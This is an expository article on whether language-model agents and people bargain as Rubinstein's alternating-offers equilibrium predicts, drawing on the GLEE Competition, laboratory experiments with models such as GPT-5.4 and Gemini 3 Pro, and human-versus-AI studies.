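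That league also has no discounting, so a deal in the last round scores as much as the same deal in the first. With both discount factors equal to 1, Rubinstein's formula gives zero divided by zero. If the agents knew each other's preferences, backward induction would instead favour the agent that made the last offer. ANAC included discount factors in 2011 and 2012, but in 2012 it also kept reservation values private.

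### Equilibrium shares in the GLEE Competition

The GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments) Competition of August 2026 came closer to Rubinstein's setting. According to ACL's *GLEE Competition* (2026), which offered $6,000 in prizes, agents played live against people and other agents in bargaining, buying and selling, and persuasion games. In the bargaining game, players alternate offers on how to split a pot of money, and each has its own discount factor. Some games hide the horizon, the opponent's discount factor, or both. Either player can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

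The organisers scored each payoff by its percentile among payoffs from the same game settings and role, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the conversion from a percentile z, written as a fraction, to a game rating:

rating = 2000 + 8000(z − 0.5).

A median result therefore earns 2,000 points, and each percentile point is worth 80. An agent's overall rating moves towards the ratings of its latest games.

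*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an agent that calculates equilibrium shares and makes no language-model calls during play. When the agent knows the horizon, it uses Ståhl's backward induction. Otherwise, it uses Rubinstein's formula and multiplies both discount factors by 0.97 to allow for the game ending.

The agent then adjusts its demand using payoffs from past games. It caps the equilibrium share at 70% of the pot. If the result is below 52% or below a target based on past payoffs, the agent raises it to the higher of the two. It never demands more than 80%. In early rounds, the target is the 90th percentile of what past players got in the same position, and it later falls to the 25th.

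For example, suppose the pot is 100, the horizon is unknown and the target is 55. If the agent has a δ of 1 and its opponent has a δ of 0.8, the equilibrium demand is about 91, and the agent asks for 70. If the discount factors are swapped, the equilibrium demand is about 12, and the agent asks for 55. An early version of the agent opened below an even split whenever the opponent would make the last offer, as backward induction recommends. Srivastava and Aqlan call this their largest design error.

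To measure what the adjustments were worth, they took 4,000 of the agent's bargaining games from each of three periods and replayed them under different policies. Each simulated opponent repeated its recorded offers and accepted any offer above a fixed threshold consistent with its recorded decisions.

| Policy | Rating points lost per game, all replays | Points lost where the log fixed every opponent move |
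|---|---|---|
| Without the limits and targets | 274–330 | 251–429 |
| Equilibrium play only | 1,994–2,007 | 418–678 |
| Even splits only | 1,074–1,136 | 443–603 |

Limiting equilibrium demands was therefore worth about 3 to 4 percentile points. The equilibrium-only policy, which also dropped the agent's other safeguards, lost about 25. Most of this loss depends on guesses about how opponents would have responded to offers they never received. The simulated opponents soon stop conceding, and 30–34% of the equilibrium-only replays ended without a deal. The loss of 418–678 points, or about 5 to 8 percentile points, is better supported. Where the log fixed the opponent's moves, always splitting evenly did about as badly as equilibrium play.

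Even these figures may be too high. When Srivastava and Aqlan tried a different rule change in live games, the loss was 188 points, compared with more than 350 in their replay.

### What opponents accepted

In the same records, 93% of opponents that had both accepted and rejected offers behaved as if they had a single acceptance threshold. More patient opponents held out for more, as the model predicts. In one common setting, where the agent had a δ of 0.95 and answered the first offer, the median threshold was about 28% of the pot for other agents with a δ of 0.8 and 51–52% for those with a δ of 1.

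Under Rubinstein's formula, the acceptance threshold rises much more steeply with δ than the fitted thresholds do. Without a deadline, an opponent with a δ of 0.8 should accept about 17% of the pot, and one with a δ of 1 should hold out for all of it. The comparison is rough because the fitted thresholds come from games with a known deadline.

Opponents were also more likely to accept offers of exactly half. In games where both the horizon and the opponent's patience were hidden, they accepted 83% of opening offers that gave them half the pot, compared with 61% of offers in the comparison group, where the agent proposed 0.48. Opening with an even split didn't improve results overall, though. The rule change that lost 188 points in live games was to open every game that way and accept lower offers early on, which produced quicker deals on worse terms.

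### Estimating the opponent's patience

An agent that uses Rubinstein's formula has to estimate the opponent's discount factor when the game hides it. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that starts with ten candidate values from 0.5 to 0.99, all equally likely. Each time the opponent makes an offer, the agent compares the share the opponent asks for with the share each candidate value predicts. It then gives more weight to the values whose predictions were closer and uses the weighted average in the formula.

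In one game, a single odd offer raised the agent's estimate of its opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own δ is 0.9, that change lowers its equilibrium demand from 69% of the pot to 47%. Arnold reports that the jump turned a fair opening into a large concession. An offer is good evidence of patience only if the opponent chose it the way the model assumes, and the opponents that caused this problem were erratic or reversed direction. Arnold's remedy was to blend each new set of weights with the old set, with the old set counting for three quarters of the blend at the first update and less later. In a test with a rational opponent, this cut the average error after three offers from 0.053 to 0.023.

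Arnold also limited shares to 30–70% of the pot in games with no stated horizon or a discount factor very close to 1, because the raw formula can give one side the whole pot in those cases. In ordinary games with a known horizon, the agent kept the share from backward induction.

The agent's estimates of its opponents made little difference to its results. In simulated bargaining against 11 types of opponent, its average score was 0.238 with all the estimates switched on and 0.234 with fixed guesses instead. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no clear benefit in live bargaining from giving an agent a more detailed description of its opponent's behaviour. The estimated gain was 2.5 percentile points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

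### Does this refute the model?

An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, but it can be a poor reply to anyone else, so these results do not show that Rubinstein was wrong. Suppose an agent with a δ of 0.9 meets an opponent with a δ of 0.8 that insists on half the pot. The agent's equilibrium strategy is to demand 71.4% and refuse anything below 64.3%, so the two never agree. If the discount factors are swapped, the agent demands only 35.7%, although it could have had 50%. A rational player who knew the opponent's threshold would offer an even split in both cases.

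Arnold's simulations partly fit this explanation. The agent scored best, at 0.467, against an opponent programmed to play the theoretical optimum, and worst, at 0.011, against one that never conceded. But it scored 0.429 against an opponent that chose at random, so a good score doesn't require a rational opponent.

The other difficulty is that an agent can raise its expected percentile by lowering its expected payoff. Suppose 60% of past players in some position got exactly 50 points, 20% got less and 20% got more. Counting ties as half, a payoff of 50 is at the 50th percentile and 51 is at the 80th. An agent could take 50 now, or hold out for 51 with a 60% chance of success and otherwise get 40, at the 10th percentile. Holding out lowers its expected payoff from 50 to 46.6 but raises its expected percentile from 50 to 52. Rubinstein's players care only about their own payoffs, so the model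 doesn't predict how agents scored by percentile would bargain.

Ratings also depend on who else is playing. Galat and Rizoiu's agent climbed to a bargaining rating of 2,431 on 29 August and fell nearly 400 points within a day, although its play hadn't changed. Earlier, the same opponents had gone from accepting 45% of the pair's near-equal offers to accepting 33% in 18 hours.

The acceptance thresholds are better evidence about the model because they come from decisions rather than ratings. They show that GLEE opponents responded to patience much less than Rubinstein's players would. But many of those opponents were also competing for percentiles, which gave them a reason to refuse offers below what other players usually got, however much they lost by delaying.

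## Do language models, and people facing them, bargain as the equilibrium predicts?

In laboratory experiments, which avoid the GLEE Competition's percentile scoring, language models nearly always reach a deal, and the more patient side tends to get more. But they take longer to agree than the theory predicts, and they divide the gains more evenly.

### Early tests

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over the price of an item. In the part that tested Rubinstein's formula, both knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and the seller made the first offer. Deng and colleagues inferred the agents' discount factor, δ, from the prices rather than assigning one. They used the result that when two players are equally patient, the one who offers first gets a share of the gains equal to 1/(1 + δ). Sellers got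 about 63% of the gains when the prompts described both agents as patient, which implies a δ of 0.59, and about 78% when the prompts described both as busy and keen to close quickly, which implies a δ of 0.28.

This is a weak test because any seller's share between 50% and 100% fits some δ between 0 and 1. The formula also implies that the seller's share doesn't depend on how much there is to gain, and the share was roughly constant once the buyer's value was at least twice the seller's cost. But a fixed rule of taking 63% would produce the same pattern. The opener gained when both sides were impatient, as the theory predicts, but the "busy" prompt also included an instruction for the seller to settle for a slightly lower price, so it changed more than patience. A stronger test would be to set the discount factors first and then check whether the agents reach the predicted split.

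In *STRIDE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play both sides of bargaining games with known deadlines of three, six or nine rounds. Unaided, GPT-4o reached the equilibrium 34–50% of the time. When it could write its own code, the rate fell to 18–35%. With ready-made functions for the steps of backward induction, the rate was 74–91%. Li and colleagues ran only ten random games for each deadline, but the improvement with ready-made functions is large. They told GPT-4o to assume a rational opponent, so expecting a stubborn opponent doesn't explain its failures.

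Because of these errors, an unaided buyer that made the first offer to a seller with the tools in three-round games paid an average of 0.43 of the gains from trade, compared with an average equilibrium price of 0.22.

### Information, messages and deadlines

The GLEE Competition grew out of a dataset that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) describe in *GLEE*. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 played about 80,000 games, about 34,000 of them alternating-offers bargaining. Shapira and colleagues used regressions to estimate how the rules affected two scores, efficiency and fairness. Efficiency is the players' total payoff after discounting, as a share of the pot. Fairness is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes everything.

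| Change to the rules | Effect on efficiency (percentage points) | Effect on fairness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding each player's discount factor from the other | +1.2 to +2.9 | +2.8 to +3.8 |
| Allowing written messages | +0.6 to +1.9 | +0.9 to +1.7 |
| A long, unknown horizon instead of 12 known rounds | +3.0 to +3.7 | −0.2 to +0.8 |

The ranges show how each effect varied with the other two rules. All the effects are small, but the theory predicts none of the gains in efficiency. If both players know each other's discount factors, they should agree at once with or without a deadline, so messages can't make bargaining more efficient. Hiding the discount factors should reduce efficiency or leave it unchanged. Hiding them may have helped because agents that can't compare their patience fall back on an even split, which other agents readily accept. The rise in fairness fits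 this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Nine models negotiating supply contracts

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors but suggested no strategy. They compared the results with an equilibrium for bargaining under this kind of private information.

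The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, where only a seller facing low demand needs a second round. After discounting, they kept 66% of the possible gains, versus 96% in equilibrium.

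The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but captured more of the gains before discounting (98.9% against 91.0%). They seem to have used the extra rounds to look for better terms. Agents delayed even when waiting greatly reduced the deal's value to the buyer. With a δ of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, they took 2.63 rounds, although a deal in round 3 is worth only 16% as much to that buyer as the same deal in round 1.

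With those discount factors, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the gains, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer had a δ of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91%, but buyers got 71%. Patience moved the split in the predicted direction, but by 31 percentage points instead of 78. For all nine models, splits were closer to even than the equilibrium predicts.

The four factors in Liang and Xu's experiment (patience, the buyer's demand, who opened and the model's capability tier) together explained only 15.4% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience explained 13.8%, which is 90% of the explained variation, so Liang and Xu call it the strongest driver of the split. Most of the variation came from other sources, including differences between providers.

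When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These averages don't show which model bargains better, since each model was on both sides. In matches between the three providers' strongest models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller. Rubinstein's formula doesn't account for who trained the agent, but two firms with the same costs of delay could get quite different deals because they chose different models.

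Going first made almost no difference on average. Buyers got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. This small gap is weak evidence for or against the theory, because the predicted effect of opening depends on the discount factors. Both sides knew that talks would end after ten rounds, and the side that didn't open would make the last offer. If both sides have a δ of 0.9 and know the demand, backward induction gives the opener only about 34%. At the more lopsided discount factors, the deadline hardly matters and the opener should have a modest advantage.

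### Choosing an agent's patience

In Rubinstein's model, one discount factor represents both strategic and economic patience. Liang and Xu separate the two because AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, while a firm's cost of delay depends on things like human review and approval. The firm can't easily change that cost, but it can use the prompt to set its agent's strategic patience to any value.

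Suppose a firm has a δ of 0.7 and its agent makes the first offer to an opponent with a δ of 0.9. If the agent bargains with the true value, it gets 27.0% of the pie. If the firm instead instructs it to use 0.9, and the opponent believes this, the agent gets 52.6%. In equilibrium the players agree at once, so the firm gains from appearing more patient without having to wait. But if the higher demand delays the deal by two rounds, the 52.6% is worth only 25.8% to the firm, slightly less than the 27.0% it would have got by using the true value.

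Liang and Xu tested this by giving one agent a δ of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 against an opponent with 0.9, then valuing the results at the firm's real δ. When the real δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated the firm's patience. As buyers, three models did best with an overstated δ, four with the true one and two with an understated one. When the real δ was 0.9, all nine did best as sellers with the true value, but five did better as buyers with a lower one.

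Understating patience never helps in Rubinstein's model. It could help these agents because they don't agree at once, and impatient ones settle sooner. Some of the gains may also be due to chance, since Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings and measured its gain on the same games.

The experiment made every instruction credible by telling the opponent the discount factor as a fact, but a firm in a real negotiation can't rely on this. Suppose the opponent opens, and thinks the agent's δ is 0.7 when the prompt has set it at 0.9. The opponent offers 18.9%, but the agent refuses anything below 47.4%. The firm then loses 30% of the value of any deal for each round it takes the opponent to work out what the agent will accept. Announcing the higher value may not help, because an impatient firm can make the same announcement just as easily. For the instruction to move the opening offer,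 the firm needs a commitment that gives the opponent some reason to believe that the agent will follow the instruction and that the firm won't change it halfway through. Liang and Xu leave bargaining with undisclosed patience to later research.

### People against language models

Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people to play GLEE's games against language models. In bargaining, people who made the first offer earned 6.6 points more than a reference model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the same role, while people who responded to the first offer earned 17.1 points less. The correlation between the first offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first number they hear. People would also produce this pattern if they accepted more opening offers.

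Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, ran a more controlled experiment with 78 people at the University of Osaka. Each played ten rounds of the three-stage game, with 100 points to divide in each round. The discount factors were 0.6 for the opener and 0.4 for the responder, which make the equilibrium opening offer 16 points. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and two groups of 26 bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one GPT-5.4 group, nobody received the AI's earnings. In the other, each person had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned from somebody else, so refusing an AI's offer could cost another participant money.

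| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Share of offers below 50 that people accepted | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4, earnings go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% | 0% |

Only two of the 390 opening offers that people made were as low as 16. GPT-5.4's opening offers were just as far from the equilibrium but varied much less. It offered 40 in 128 of 130 games in the group where nobody received its earnings, and in 125 of 130 games in the other group.

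People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, whether or not a person might benefit. But when a person might benefit, refusals of offers below 50 fell from 18 to 3. The payment rule also halved what responders could expect to lose by refusing, which by itself should have made refusals more common. Concern for the other participant is therefore a plausible explanation, although the evidence comes from few refusals by a small group of people.

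Refusing an offer of 40 cannot raise a responder's payoff in this game, because even all 100 points a round later would be worth only 40 to them. People still refused such offers. In the group where nobody received GPT-5.4's earnings, people refused its opening offers 18 times, and each time they made a counteroffer that would have left them worse off than accepting. The same was true of 11 of the 15 refusals when people bargained with each other.

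Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth reported similar behaviour in 1989, in the experiment from which Fu and colleagues took their game. People bargaining with each other didn't closely follow the equilibrium under various deadlines and discount factors. Openers had an advantage, and the pattern of refusals and counteroffers suggested that people cared about fairness as well as money. Openers in Osaka also earned more when people played each other, averaging 51 points against responders' 38. But the openers were also more patient and would have made the last offer, so going first may not explain the whole difference.

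People moved slowly towards the equilibrium as they gained experience. Their opening offers fell by about 0.9 points per round, and responders became more willing to accept offers below 50. In the last five rounds, people were more likely to refuse such offers from another person than from GPT-5.4.

### Why are the splits so even?

An opener who expects opponents to refuse low offers is right to offer more than the equilibrium amount. This explains people's offers to GPT-5.4 well. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to each possible opening offer 100 times. When it refused, it usually offered the opener 60 points, which are worth 36 after a one-round delay. If the opener accepts that counteroffer, the expected payoffs are as follows.

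| Opening offer to GPT-5.4 | Chance that it accepts | Opener's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

GPT-5.4 accepts nearly every offer above this, so a higher offer only gives points away. People offered 38.2 on average, so they were close to the most profitable offer. GPT-5.4 would almost always refuse the equilibrium offer of 16, which would leave the opener with about 36.

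GPT-5.4 often refuses first-stage offers below 40, as if 40 points next round were worth 40 now. When it turns down 30 and proposes to keep 40, that 40 is worth only 16 after discounting, though the counteroffer is the correct equilibrium offer for the second stage. Either a failure to apply the discount factor or a preference against unequal splits could explain the refusals.

GPT-5.4's own opening offers are also hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues asked it for 260 more, with reasons, and it offered 40 in 75% of cases and 16 in 10%. Its reasons mostly concerned discounting and getting the offer accepted, and rarely mentioned fairness. In one example, it argued that the responder couldn't get more than 16 by refusing, and that 40 would make accepting attractive. But it had reached 16 by supposing that the responder might get all 100 points at the third stage, even though the opener makes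 the offer then. The correct calculation starts from the 40 points the responder can keep at the second stage. Both calculations give 16 only because the two discount factors in this game add up to 1, so even a model that offers 16 may not have solved the game. An offer of 40 could come from not looking far enough ahead, since it would be correct if the game ended after two stages.

Errors in calculation probably explain less of the tendency towards even splits in Liang and Xu's experiment. When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer, it reached agreement sooner, but the division of the gains didn't measurably change. Gemini 3 Pro explicitly discussed both sides' patience and opened by claiming 82–92% of the gains, yet its results as a buyer were further from the equilibrium than those of GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max. It got more than the equilibrium share, so it had little reason to bargain differently.

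Models may also have learned norms of fairness from human writing. GPT-5.4's usual offer of 40 is close to what people in Osaka offered each other. But similar training text probably isn't the whole explanation, because models from different providers divide things differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including alternating offers. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, around the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Differences in later training could explain this, but neither Affonso nor Liang and Xu tested that by varying the training. GPT-4o's behaviour in STRIDE also counts against a fixed norm. As an unaided seller in three-round games against a buyer with the tools to calculate the equilibrium, it sold at an average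 price of 0.13, almost exactly the equilibrium price.

Affonso's results for newer models show how a sensible reply to an opponent can look like a failure of backward induction. In ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction predicts that rational players will defect from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. It was playing against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Cooperating until the final round is the best reply to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time even in round 10, when its opponent could no longer reward or punish it, so strategy alone can't explain that choice.
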